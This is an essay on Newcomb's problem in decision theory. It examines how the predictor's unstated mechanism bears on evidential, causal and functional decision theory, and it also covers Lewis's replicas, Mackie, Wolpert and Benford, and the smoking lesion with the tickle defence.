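# When a Predictor's Mechanism Matters to Rational Choice: Newcomb's Problem and Similar Cases

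## Newcomb's problem and the details its usual statement omits

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. A person must choose whether to take one box or two, and someone has already stocked the boxes based on a prediction of that choice. Philosophers still disagree about which option is rational. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it through a mutual friend at a cocktail party (*Thinking Inside the Boxes*, Slate, 2002). Nozick published an essay on it in 1969 and returned to it in 1974 and in his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality* (Schmidtz and Wright, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, 2008).

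Most versions of the problem include the predictor's success rate but omit its mechanism, the process by which it reaches its prediction. Whether this omission matters depends on which theory of rational choice one applies and on what the chooser believes about the mechanism.

### The boxes and the two arguments

*Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's 1974 column in *Scientific American*, includes a short statement of the problem by Nozick. You have enormous confidence in a Being who predicts choices. He has correctly predicted many of yours, and the choices of many other people in this situation. Box 1 contains $1,000. Box 2 contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take only Box 2 ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). If the Being predicted that you would take only Box 2, he put the million in it. If he predicted that you would take both, or that you would let some random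 event decide, he left it empty. He makes his prediction, then fills Box 2 or leaves it empty, and then you choose. You know all of this. In most later versions, Box 1 is transparent and Box 2 is opaque.

| | The predictor foresaw one-boxing, so the opaque box is full | The predictor foresaw two-boxing, so the opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

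Nozick gave an argument for each choice. The argument from expected utility is that you should take only the opaque box because the predictor is reliable. If you take both boxes, the Being has almost certainly foreseen it, and you will get $1,000. If you take only the opaque box, he has almost certainly foreseen that too, and you will get $1 million.

The argument from dominance starts from the fact that the Being has already either put the million in the box or left it out. If the million is there, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and one-boxing brings $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing brings $1,000 and one-boxing brings nothing. One option dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world, and two-boxing does better by $1,000 in both cases.

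Some readers took the second argument for an attempt to outwit the Being. Nozick replied that this is too simple, because people who accept the argument expect to leave with only $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes. Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. The other 22 writers proposed cheating or thought the set-up impossible or contradictory.

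Many correspondents objected that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, which fails here because a full box is far more likely given one-boxing. Nozick had formulated that restriction and then rejected it. An act can change our estimate of whether a state holds without influencing the state, and he came to think that only influence should stop us from applying dominance. Much of the later debate concerns that claim. One-boxers add that they end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists answer that the problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality.

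### Two formulas and a threshold

Evidential decision theory (EDT) generalises the first argument. Suppose you learned, as a piece of news, that you had done a certain act: how good an outcome would you then expect? EDT recommends the act with the best answer. In symbols, the value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

where S runs over the possible states of the world, P(S | A) is the chooser's probability for a state given the act, and u measures how good the resulting outcome is.

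Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose effects you expect to be best. It has several formulations, which agree about Newcomb's problem. The philosopher David Lewis gave one in 1981:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the chooser cares about depend causally on the available acts. EDT uses the probability of a state *given* the act, whereas Lewis's formula uses the same probability of K for every act. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser weighs two dependency hypotheses: that the opaque box is full whatever she does, and that it is empty whatever she does.

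Let R stand for the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the prediction is right given the act chosen, and take it as equal for both acts. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works through the case of R = 0.9, with every dollar worth as much as every other:

V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

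EDT therefore favours one box by a wide margin. To find how poor a predictor can be before that changes, leave R as an unknown. One-boxing comes out ahead when

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

which rearranges to 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. A predictor only slightly better than a coin is enough. The exact figure depends on the ratio of the prizes: if the visible sum were a tenth of the hidden one, the threshold would rise to 0.55.

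The CDT calculation instead uses q, the probability that the chooser assigns to the box being full. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the values of q and R. So the two theories conflict whenever R exceeds 0.5005.

Nozick did not expect people to disagree over such a wide range of accuracies. He presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal thinks he was mistaken, and points to the many later writers who discuss the problem with a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time. The arithmetic supports Neal, at least under EDT, because anyone who accepts the calculation at 0.99 has no reason within the theory to abandon it at 0.6. At that accuracy, taking one box still has an expected payoff of $600,000, against $401,000 for taking both.

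The result depends on the words "given the act chosen" in the definition of R. If 99 people out of 100 take both boxes, a predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everybody is right 99 per cent of the time overall. But it never fills the opaque box, and its accuracy for one-boxers is zero, so EDT recommends two-boxing. Neal reports that the philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that high overall accuracy alone does not determine a solution to the problem.

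*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presents a third theory, FDT, which recommends the output that would be best if every process computing the chooser's decision function gave that output. An accurate model of the chooser contains something like a copy of that function, so FDT recommends one-boxing when the predictor uses such a model.

### Material, procedure and record

Nozick suggested that the Being might be a graduate student from another planet who measures our brains to check a theory of terrestrial psychology, or might be God. These candidates have very little in common apart from their track record. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, Gallow makes the predictor an evil genius who scanned your brain several years ago. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer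 simulation. Neal requires the predictor to be part of the physical world and excludes an omniscient being who sees the future directly, which rules out God, Nozick's second candidate.

We can describe a predictor at three levels. The first is its *material*, such as neurons, silicon, or paper and ink. The second is its *procedure*, meaning what it examines and how it uses that to make a forecast. One predictor might sort people by age and education and predict the more common choice in each group, while another might simulate a single person's thoughts in detail. The third is its *record of success*, meaning how often it is right about people who take one box and how often it is right about people who take both. We can't infer the procedure from the record, since both of those predictors could in principle be right nine times in ten. Different materials can also carry out the same procedure.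 For example, a clerk with a filing cabinet can sort people into groups as well as a computer can, though more slowly.

A substrate-neutral description of a system covers what the system does and omits what realises it. For a predictor, this could mean omitting the material but keeping the procedure, or omitting both and keeping only the track record. Omitting only the material assumes that the rational choice is the same whether the predictor is a brain or a machine, so long as it works in the same way. Omitting the procedure too requires the much stronger assumption that the rational choice is the same however the predictor works, so long as it succeeds equally often.

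Evidence for the narrower claim is not evidence for the wider one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the predictor's model and the chooser to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that give the same answer to the same sum, even if their designs differ. The comparison makes it plausible that the material is irrelevant, but it depends on both devices doing arithmetic. If one of them merely displayed a number that had matched the other's in the past, their record of agreement would be the same, but there would no longer be this reason to expect their next answers to agree.

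Even the narrower claim needs some care, because a description of what the predictor is made of often also suggests how it predicts. "God" suggests foreknowledge and "an alien student with a brain scanner" suggests measurement, so a reader who swaps one for the other may change more than the predictor's substance. There may also be an exception when the predictor simulates the chooser, because on some views of consciousness, whether the simulation has experiences of its own might depend on what it runs on.

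Specialists disagree about how much of this belongs to the problem. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends CDT, includes part of a mechanism in his definition, where each act has an associated type of brain state and the prediction correlates with that state. Neal, who lists thirteen conditions of his own, thinks this unduly restricts how the predictor operates. Huw Price and Yang Liu, whose essay Gallow reviews, hold that the chooser should regard a decision to one-box as causing the earlier prediction, in which case EDT and CDT agree. Gallow observes that the contributors use one name for several different decisions. Because the problem leaves so many parts unstated, two philosophers who give different answers may not be answering the same question.

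### When an omitted detail matters

Most of the details that the usual statement of Newcomb's problem leaves out, such as the colour of the boxes, plainly don't matter. A working rule for identifying the ones that do is the *relevance test*: an omitted detail matters to a theory if there are two ways of filling it in, both compatible with the description, under which the theory ranks the options differently. The same detail can therefore matter to one theory but not to another.

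Describing the predictor only as "better than chance" does not settle what EDT recommends. At an accuracy of 0.5002, EDT values one-boxing at $500,200 and two-boxing at $500,800, so it recommends two-boxing. At 0.51, the values are $510,000 and $491,000, so it recommends one-boxing. The exact accuracy does not affect what CDT recommends, as long as the box's contents do not depend causally on the choice.

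The order of events matters under CDT but not under EDT. Suppose we know only that the contents of the opaque box match the choice 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice a person makes. The Being may have stocked the box yesterday, or he may wait until you announce your decision and stock it then, making a mistake one time in ten. In both cases, EDT gives one-boxing an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. CDT recommends two-boxing in the first case but one-boxing in the second, where your announcement causes the contents of the box. Nozick's statement specifies that the prediction comes first. One of the magazine's correspondents, Robert Heppe, nevertheless called the situation "isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly". For the purpose of choosing, that equivalence is acceptable under EDT but not under CDT.

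Gallow gives an example that is more directly about how the predictor works. If you think you can make up your mind in some way that the predictor cannot foresee, EDT recommends doing so and keeping the sure money, since your choice is then no evidence about the prediction. If you think the predictor can foresee your choice however you make it, EDT recommends giving up the sure money. CDT recommends keeping it in either case.

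In all these examples, the details affect what each theory recommends only through the chooser's beliefs, because the probabilities in both formulas are hers. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes this explicit by defining EDT and CDT on a variable that stands for the agent's own model of the world, which may differ from the world itself. A detail of the mechanism that is missing from her model cannot change what either theory recommends to her, though it may change what she wins. In the relevance test, filling in a detail therefore means supposing that the chooser believes it.

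A game show invented by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), which Neal discusses, shows how much the predictor's method can matter. An oracle named Cassandra interviews the contestants and then predicts their choices with 99 per cent accuracy. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only whether she was one. Neal points out that the student knows philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. EDT and CDT both recommend that she take both boxes.

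Suppose instead that she has just begun her studies, has not heard what her fellow students think of the problem, and considers herself typical of them. Her choice is then good evidence of what most of them would do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. EDT recommends one-boxing, while CDT still recommends two-boxing. Only the chooser's knowledge differs between the two versions; Cassandra's procedure and her 99 per cent record are the same. To exclude cases like the first, Neal requires that nothing the chooser knows should alter her probability that the prediction is right, given her act. The usual statement of the problem omits this condition, and a figure for the predictor's accuracy does not guarantee it.

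The predictor's actual mechanism, whether or not the chooser knows it, bears on a different question, namely which decision theory's followers end up richer. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who can make a whole population adopt one decision theory. If the predictor relies only on traits that the policy does not affect, such as age, sex and education, it fills the boxes just as often under either theory, and CDT followers end up $1,000 richer each, on average. If it measures something that a person's decision theory affects, such as neural activity, it may predict two-boxing more often for CDT followers than for EDT followers. With the standard prizes, EDT followers do better on average once the difference in the probability of that prediction exceeds 0.001.

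## A predictor whose method is not stated

Some philosophers think it is harmless to leave out the predictor's method, because the choice is the same under any method that fits the story. Others think the problem has no definite answer until someone supplies the method, or that no method could fit the story.

### Lewis's replicas

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that much of the story is inessential. He started from three conditions. You may take a thousand dollars or leave it. You may also receive a million, but nothing you do now affects whether you receive it. You receive the million if and only if someone predicts that you will leave the thousand.

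He then loosened the third condition in stages. The prediction need not come before the choice. Filling the box in advance is one good way to ensure that the choice cannot affect its contents, but a prediction made at the same time or even afterwards would do as well if the choice had no influence on it. No one has to make a prediction, either. A computer could send a pulse of current to a machine that deposits the money, without anyone forming a belief about what the pulse means. The condition then requires only a "potentially predictive process", one whose outcome could justify a prediction.

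Lewis's leading example of such a process is simulation. Make a replica of the chooser, put it in a replica of her situation and see whether it takes the thousand. The replica might be a copy made atom for atom, a scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper. It need not be a good one, either. Lewis took the chooser's estimate of how likely the process is to be right if she takes the thousand, and her estimate of how likely it is to be right if she leaves it, and averaged the two. EDT and CDT conflict when this average exceeds

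(1 + r) / 2

where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With the standard prizes this is the familiar 0.5005, so a very poor replica is enough.

The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position. This is how Lewis arrived at the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which two people choose separately. Each does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. In Lewis's version, each prisoner acts as the other's predictor. Each can take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. They therefore get $1,000 each if both take it and $1 million each if both leave it.

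Lewis kept the condition that the choice has no effect on the million, and the chooser's own estimate of how reliable the process is. EDT and CDT use nothing else about the predictor. Once the chooser has settled both points, learning that the process runs on beads instead of neurons cannot change either theory's recommendation unless it changes her mind about one of those points. This is a good reason to leave the mechanism out, but only if the description already includes both points, and a description that gives only a success rate does not.

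In 1979, before FDT existed, Lewis was looking for the features that make EDT and CDT disagree. A fellow prisoner with a background like yours might match your choice as often as a program that computes your decision function. EDT and CDT would treat the two cases alike, but FDT might not.

José Luis Bermúdez, a philosopher who doubts that Newcomb's problem ever arises in real life, rejects Lewis's last step. *Against Newcomb* (2025), a blog post that defends a similar doubt, summarises his objection. Bermúdez argues that in a genuine Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner's choice is independent of the other's. If a prisoner is confident that they both reason alike, she no longer faces an independent player, and her problem is no longer a game in the technical sense. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, replies that this argument is unsound and that Lewis was right. The dispute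 affects which situations count as Prisoner's Dilemmas, but not what EDT or CDT recommends to someone with Lewis's probabilities, because neither formula has a term for whether the correlated process is a player.

### Accuracy overall and accuracy for each act

Isaac Levi objected to overall accuracy figures in his 1975 paper *Newcomb's Many Problems*. According to Neal, Levi took a highly accurate predictor to be one that is right about nearly all the participants taken together, which does not determine how often it is right about those who choose each option.

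Suppose that 90 per cent of a population takes both boxes, and that any of four predictors of very different quality might predict these people's choices. EDT would recommend the following to a chooser who knows only the predictors' records.

| Predictor | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Right overall | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
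| Always forecasts two-boxing | 0% | 100% | 90% | $0 | $1,000 | Both boxes |
| Forecasts two-boxing at random, nine times in ten | 10% | 90% | 82% | $100,000 | $101,000 | Both boxes |
| Has slight skill | 60% | 60% | 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 | One box |
| Has considerable skill | 90% | 90% | 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box |

The first and last predictors are both "90 per cent accurate", but EDT gives opposite advice about them. The predictor with slight skill gives an EDT follower a reason to take one box, even though it is wrong four times as often as the one that always predicts two-boxing, which gives no such reason.

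What EDT responds to is how much more likely a full box is for one-boxers than for two-boxers. Let R₁ be the predictor's accuracy about one-boxers and R₂ its accuracy about two-boxers. One-boxing has the higher expected value when

R₁ + R₂ > 1.001

which is Lewis's threshold of 0.5005 for the average, multiplied by two. If a predictor ignores the person in front of it, whether it repeats one forecast or rolls a die, its two accuracies add up to exactly 1. It therefore falls short of the threshold however good its overall score is. The same holds in a population where 90 per cent take one box and the predictor always forecasts one-boxing. It is right 90 per cent of the time, the box is always full, and EDT recommends taking both boxes and leaving with $1,001,000.

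Neal replies to Levi that it is natural to require the same accuracy for each act, since accuracy for each act measures the predictor's skill and does not depend on how many people choose each option. This requirement solves the problem, but by adding it Neal concedes that a phrase like "right 90 per cent of the time" was an inadequate summary. By the relevance test, the accuracy for each act matters to EDT but not to CDT, which recommends both boxes in every row of the table.

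### A preference for theories that need fewer details

An informal argument from online discussions of Newcomb's problem treats decision theories as tools. One theory recommends taking one box in anything that resembles Newcomb's problem, without further information. Under a second theory, the problem is underspecified, and the recommendation might change with more information about the predictor. The first theory seems more useful. One reply is that this depends on what counts as resembling Newcomb's problem. If the predictor has been going by hair colour, the theory that requires more information may be the better guide.

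Suppose, for example, that 100 red-haired and 100 dark-haired people play. Ninety of the red-haired players take one box, and ninety of the dark-haired players take both. The predictor looks only at their hair, and forecasts one-boxing for the red-haired and two-boxing for the dark-haired. Of the 100 people who take one box, 90 have red hair, so the predictor is right about 90 per cent of them. It is also right about 90 per cent of the people who take both, so it meets the stricter standard of equal accuracy for each act.

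One-boxers leave with $900,000 on average, and two-boxers with $101,000. But every red-haired player faces a full box and every dark-haired player an empty one. Two-boxers therefore get $1,000 more than one-boxers with the same hair colour, with $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if they are red-haired and $1,000 rather than nothing if they are dark-haired. One-boxers have the higher average only because most of them have red hair.

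Like Cassandra's philosophy student, a chooser who knows her own hair colour and the predictor's method can work out what is in the box, and EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. If she knows only the two accuracy figures, EDT recommends taking one. CDT recommends taking both whether or not she knows the method. So if not needing details of the mechanism counts in a theory's favour, it favours CDT over EDT, at least when the chooser is sure that her choice does not affect what is in the box. The informal argument assumed that the theory recommending one-boxing would need fewer of these details.

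The fact that a theory needs few details is a weak reason to favour it. A theory on which everyone should take one box, even when the predictor tosses a coin, would need even fewer. A better version of the argument would favour one-boxing only where one-boxers end up richer than otherwise similar two-boxers. We can't tell whether they do without knowing something about how the predictor works.

### Mackie's search for a mechanism that fits

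J. L. Mackie tried to supply what the story omits in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977). He called the predictor "the seer" and specified that it has correctly predicted the choice of everyone who has played so far. Even a perfect record does not establish that the seer is accurate for each choice, since every player so far may have taken both boxes.

Mackie considered how the seer might have achieved this record. In one group of cases, taking both boxes makes the player lose the larger prize. The seer may always put the money in and use a hidden trapdoor to remove it if the player reaches for the second box. The choice may influence the past. Or the same person may play repeatedly, so that the seer learns from each round what to expect in the next. Nobody disputes that the player should take one box in these cases.

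In other cases the seer reads the player's character. If he does so infallibly and the player had an earlier chance to shape her character, she should have become the kind of person who takes one box. If she can fool the seer, Mackie advises her to seem like a one-boxer, perhaps even to intend to be one, and then to take both boxes at the last minute. Advice is pointless if her character is already fixed and determines her choice, or if the seer is a hypnotist who makes people choose whatever he has predicted.

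The remaining possibilities are that the seer has been extremely lucky, that he uses hypnosis that people occasionally break free from, or that he relies on very good psychology that occasionally fails. In all three cases, the player should take both boxes if she can.

Each of these mechanisms fits part of the story but conflicts with another. With the trapdoor, the contents are not settled before the choice. The hypnotist leaves the player nothing to decide. If the predictor has only been lucky, she has no reason to expect the next prediction to be right. Mackie concluded that the situation, as intended, "simply cannot occur".

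Mackie's argument by elimination works only if his list of possibilities is complete, and Neal reports that Bermúdez was not convinced that it covered every conceivable one. Psychological prediction that occasionally fails also seems to fit the story better than Mackie's conclusion allows. The boxes are already filled, the player's choice is open and the seer has real skill, so the story loses only the near-certainty of the prediction. Mackie and Lewis disagree about whether near-certainty is essential. It is not essential if the problem is interesting because EDT and CDT conflict, since with Mackie's own prizes the conflict begins at an accuracy of 0.55. Neal argues that predictors using ordinary statistical patterns could be accurate enough for the theories to conflict, but he thinks that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts.

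Mackie's list has a further use, because a real chooser could not be sure which item on it she faced. According to Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, McKay argued in 2004 that an extraordinarily reliable predictor would undermine your belief that your choice has no influence on the box, and that you might come to suspect clever cheating. CDT is very sensitive to this suspicion. Let c be the chooser's probability that there is a trapdoor that never fails. If there is, taking one box brings $999,000 more than taking both. If there is not, it brings $1,000 less. CDT recommends one-boxing when

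c × 999,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000

which simplifies to c > 0.001. A follower of CDT who thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand of such a trapdoor should take one box. With Mackie's smaller prize, the figure rises to one chance in ten. Newcomb's problem rules the trapdoor out by stipulation, and philosophers can simply accept that. Someone who had only watched the predictor succeed would need a good deal of evidence about its method before she could be so confident.

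### Whether a record can justify the belief

Bermúdez's challenge is to describe a case fully and explain convincingly how a rational person could come to have the conditional probabilities that the problem requires, rather than just stipulate them. Neal quotes this challenge and tries to meet it. The challenge is reasonable, since a probability that nobody could rationally hold would tell us little about rational choice.

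*Against Newcomb* goes further and claims that no such explanation is possible. It criticizes the philosopher Terence Horgan's formulation, in which the chooser knows, without relying on any evidence about which act she will choose, that she will probably act as predicted. The post argues that there are only two ways she could know that the prediction will match her act. She might know both the prediction and the act, but then she is relying on evidence about the act. Or she might know of a mechanism that links them. If that mechanism fixes her act whatever she thinks about the payoffs, she has no decision to make. If her deliberation can still affect the outcome, she can no longer be confident that the prediction will match her act.

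The first half of this argument overlooks an ordinary kind of knowledge. You can know that two copies of this morning's newspaper have the same headline without reading either, because you know how newspapers are printed. You could also come to believe it by comparing many pairs of copies on earlier days, even if you had never heard of a printing press. The second half would be persuasive if the predictor had to be infallible. But a participant's deliberation can affect what she does and still be predictable. If thousands of earlier participants deliberated freely, and the predictor was right for 70 per cent of those who chose each option, a new participant who has no reason to think herself unusual can reasonably expect about the same accuracy.

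However, a predictor's record is weaker evidence than an understanding of its mechanism. The record supports a belief about the next case only if that case resembles the earlier ones in the respects that made the predictor succeed, and someone who does not know the method cannot tell which respects those are. The red-haired player who learns about the hair finds out that the 90 per cent figure, though correct, is an average over two groups, and that she belongs to one of them.

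### Wolpert and Benford's two games

The physicist Gregory Benford worked with Newcomb and often discussed the paradox with him. Newcomb said he would take only the opaque box, and asked why anyone would fight a God-like being. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue that the usual statement of the paradox mixes up two different games.

Let y be your choice and g the prediction. The probability of any combination of the two can be written in two ways:

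P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

These are mathematically equivalent, but Wolpert and Benford use them to represent different views of what each side controls. In the first game, the predictor sets P(g | y), the probability of each prediction given each choice, and you set P(y), the probability of each choice. You can't change the predictor's accuracy, so you should take one box. They call this reasoner Fearful. In the second game, the predictor sets P(g) and you choose independently of its prediction, so you should take both boxes. They call this reasoner Realist.

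You cannot play both games at once. Suppose that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time about each act, and that you are equally likely to choose either. If it has predicted two-boxing, there is a 90 per cent chance that you will take both boxes. If it has predicted one-boxing, the chance is 10 per cent. So your choice is not independent of the prediction, although Realist assumed it was. Wolpert and Benford prove that, for any accuracy above one half, the two can be independent only if you are certain to choose one particular option. Because the conflict arises for almost any level of accuracy, they call the predictor's perfection a red herring. They conclude that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed", and that it has a unique answer once someone specifies the game.

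Their proof is sound, but it does not describe what most two-boxers believe. Neal objects that the second game drops the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. A follower of CDT can accept that her choice is strongly correlated with the prediction and deny only that it causes the prediction. Two barometers in the same town are correlated in this way, though neither affects the other.

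The first game, Fearful's, also has a defect. Wolpert and Benford acknowledge in a note that your choice in this game causally influences the prediction, and that in an ordinary game with this structure you would move first, contrary to Newcomb's story. Fearful's game therefore leaves out the causal independence of the boxes, and the other game leaves out the predictor's skill, though the original problem includes both.

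The same neglect of causation explains why their analysis, as they point out, is unchanged if the prediction comes after the choice, even if the algorithm directly observes that choice. Lewis also allowed the prediction to come later, but only if the choice had no effect on it. An algorithm that observes your choice violates that condition, so CDT recommends taking one box, as it does when the Being waits for your announcement.

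### The view that no mechanism would help

Levi, Mackie, and Wolpert and Benford all think the answer depends on details that the story omits or cannot coherently include. Slezak thinks it is a mistake to look for those details. In his view, the problem is a puzzle because the link between the choice and the box is inexplicable, and anyone who explains the link has replaced the puzzle with a different one. He compares Newcomb's problem to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise, where the task is to find the flaw in the argument, and calculating when Achilles would overtake the tortoise does not do that.

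Slezak mainly argues against the idea that an earlier brain state causes both the choice and the prediction. The philosopher Ellery Eells wrote in 1982 that any plausible account of successful prediction must include such a common cause. Slezak replies that the brain state that matters is the one that constitutes the decision, and that this state cannot cause an earlier prediction unless causes work backwards. If the predictor relies on some earlier state, the chooser might still choose differently from what that state suggests, and Slezak holds that a reliable predictor would foresee that too. He concludes that the chooser is playing against herself and that the problem is a disguised paradox of self-reference with no right answer.

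Slezak's own version of the story weakens this argument, because his predictor is right 95 per cent of the time. An earlier brain state could be an excellent guide to the later decision even if one person in twenty changed her mind. Only a perfect predictor would have to rule out such changes entirely.

Maitzen and Wilson (2003) also hold that the problem is defective. They claim that every genuine version contains a hidden regress that prevents anyone from understanding it, whatever the predictor's reliability, the basis of its predictions or the amounts of money. If they are right, the mechanism is irrelevant because there is no rational choice for it to affect. But their conclusion is too strong if Neal's statistical predictors are possible. Someone facing one of them would have two boxes and would have to do something, and she could use either EDT or CDT to compare her options.

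### How people respond to an unexplained predictor

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, the psychologists Shafir and Tversky (1992) treat people's choices in Newcomb's problem as a sign of "nonconsequential" reasoning, in which people fail to think through what they would do in each possible state of the world. They found a similar pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where people cooperate more often when they do not know what the other player has done. They also discuss "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they believed they could influence an outcome that is already settled, even when they do not really believe it.

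Neal takes this as a reason to describe the predictor's method in detail, since uncertainty itself may incline people towards one box. This plausibly explains why one-boxing appeals to people, but an experiment on how people choose cannot establish that they choose badly. EDT uses explicit probabilities to recommend one-boxing, so a participant who followed it would give the same answer as one who was thinking quasi-magically.

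An experiment that leaves the method unexplained cannot show that the method is irrelevant to participants. Some may take one box because of the success rate alone, and others because they have assumed a mechanism, such as a trick that empties the box. To separate these groups, an experimenter would have to tell participants about different mechanisms, keep the success rate for each act the same, and see whether their choices differed.

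## A gene or lesion that causes both the choice and the harm

A choice can be evidence of something good or bad even if nobody has predicted the choice. Neal traces the best-known problems of this kind to an example in Nozick's 1969 essay. In it, a man deciding whether to go to graduate school may carry a gene that draws people towards academic life and also makes them seriously ill in middle age. Philosophers now more often discuss the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms in 1980.

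In this imaginary case, smoking does not cause lung cancer. Smokers get cancer more often than other people only because some people have a lesion that inclines them to smoke and, separately, gives them cancer. A woman who would enjoy smoking does not know whether she has the lesion. Should she smoke?

### The same numbers as Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky and Soares use the prizes from Newcomb's problem. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the woman, and escaping cancer is worth $1 million.

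| | She does not get cancer | She gets cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain from smoking | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Smoke | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In their version, 99 per cent of people with the lesion get cancer, as do 1 per cent of people without it. They do not specify how closely the lesion is correlated with smoking. Suppose that half the population has the lesion and half the population smokes, and that 82 per cent of smokers have the lesion but only 18 per cent of non-smokers do. A smoker's chance of cancer is then

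0.82 × 0.99 + 0.18 × 0.01 = 0.8136

and a non-smoker's is 0.1864. If the woman considers herself typical, EDT assigns these values:

V(smoking) = $1,000 + 0.1864 × $1,000,000 = $187,400

V(refraining) = 0.8136 × $1,000,000 = $813,600

Applied in this simple way, EDT recommends refraining. It would do so even if the lesion were only just over 0.1 percentage points more common among smokers than non-smokers. CDT uses the same probability of cancer for both acts. Half of this population gets cancer, so CDT values refraining at $500,000 and smoking at $501,000, and recommends smoking.

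If the predictor in Newcomb's problem had an accuracy of 0.8136, EDT would value one-boxing exactly as it values refraining here, and two-boxing exactly as it values smoking. But people respond to the two problems very differently. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT and one-boxing, wrote in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* that the woman clearly should smoke. A few people disagree, though Neal knows of none. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a forum post, defends evidential reasoning in medical cases of this kind too. But one-boxing has many supporters, so many people must think that one should both take one box and smoke. EDT cannot justify that combination if the chooser's probabilities are the same in both problems.

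FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this combination by imagining a follower of CDT who can bind herself in advance. She would commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, because this would make a full box much more likely, but she would refuse to commit to not smoking, because this would not lower her risk of cancer. They conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters to the choice.

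However, this contrast depends on how the predictor works. If it bases its forecast on hair colour, a commitment to take one box does not affect the forecast, just as a commitment not to smoke does not affect the lesion. The argument's distinction is between processes that respond to a person's decision and processes that do not, and some predictors do not.

Neal attributes the combination of smoking and taking only one box to a mistake about the boxes. In the smoking problem, the woman either has the lesion or does not, and it is easy to see that she does better by smoking in both cases. In a realistic Newcomb problem, many influences might connect the choice with the prediction, and few people can picture them all. He thinks this uncertainty encourages quasi-magical thinking, and that people who fully understood the connections would take both boxes for the same reason that they would smoke.

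### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT usually reply that a thoughtful chooser would not use the probabilities above. Most statements of the problem barely explain how the lesion leads people to smoke. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) models a version where a gene causes a desire to smoke. It points out that the usual wording leaves implicit even the link between the desire and the act, which is where the tickle defence starts.

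Its name comes from a thought experiment about Newcomb's problem. Suppose you feel a tickle in your little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once you have noticed whether you feel it, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box. In the smoking problem, a craving for cigarettes corresponds to the tickle. If the lesion leads people to smoke only by making them want to, a woman who notices that she wants to smoke already has evidence that she has the lesion, and whether she then smokes gives her no more.

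Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in terms of probabilities. Let C be the presence of the lesion, A the act of smoking, and T a full description of the chooser's beliefs and desires. The first premise is that the lesion influences the act only through those beliefs and desires, so that among people who share them it makes no difference to how likely they are to smoke:

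P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so it follows that smoking makes no difference to how likely they are to have the lesion:

P(C | T and A) = P(C | T and not A)

The second premise is that the chooser knows T. Her chance of cancer depends on the lesion and not on smoking, so once she knows T, that chance is the same whether or not she smokes. EDT and CDT therefore both recommend smoking.

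The population described above could have arisen as follows. Among 1,000 people, a craving is much more common in those with the lesion. Of the people with the craving, 90 per cent smoke, as do 10 per cent of those without it, for reasons unrelated to the lesion.

| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, smokes | 405 | 45 | 90% |
| Craving, refrains | 45 | 5 | 90% |
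| No craving, smokes | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| No craving, refrains | 45 | 405 | 10% |

Of the 500 smokers, 410 have the lesion (the 82 per cent used earlier). But among people with a craving, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to have the lesion. A woman who notices her craving has an 89.2 per cent chance of cancer whether or not she smokes, and under EDT, smoking is worth $109,000 and refraining $108,000. If she notices that she has no craving, but would still get $1,000 worth of pleasure from smoking, the values are $893,000 and $892,000.

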